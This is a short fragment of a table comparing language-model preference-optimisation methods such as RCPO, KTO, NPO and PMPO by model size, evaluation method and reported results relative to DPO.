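| RCPO with Mallows | 9B | GPT-4.1-mini | Ahead of PL-DPO, behind f-RPO |
| f-RPO | 8B | Reward model, GPT-4.1-mini | – |
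| Robust Plackett–Luce | 8B | Rank correlation, GPT-4 | – |
| CPO | 13B | Translation metrics, people | Level with DPO plus SFT on translation; below DPO on chat |
| KTO | 30B | GPT-4, people, benchmarks | Mixed; often below DPO when pairs are available |
| NPO | 7B | Unlearning benchmark | Keeps general ability but scores poorly on privacy |
| D2O | 7B | Reward models, GPT-4, two raters | – |
| PMPO | 2B | Reward model, GPT-4 | Used in Dreamer 4; no outside test on language |
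| NSR | 8B | Verifier | Works on some mathematics tasks; fails on logic puzzles |
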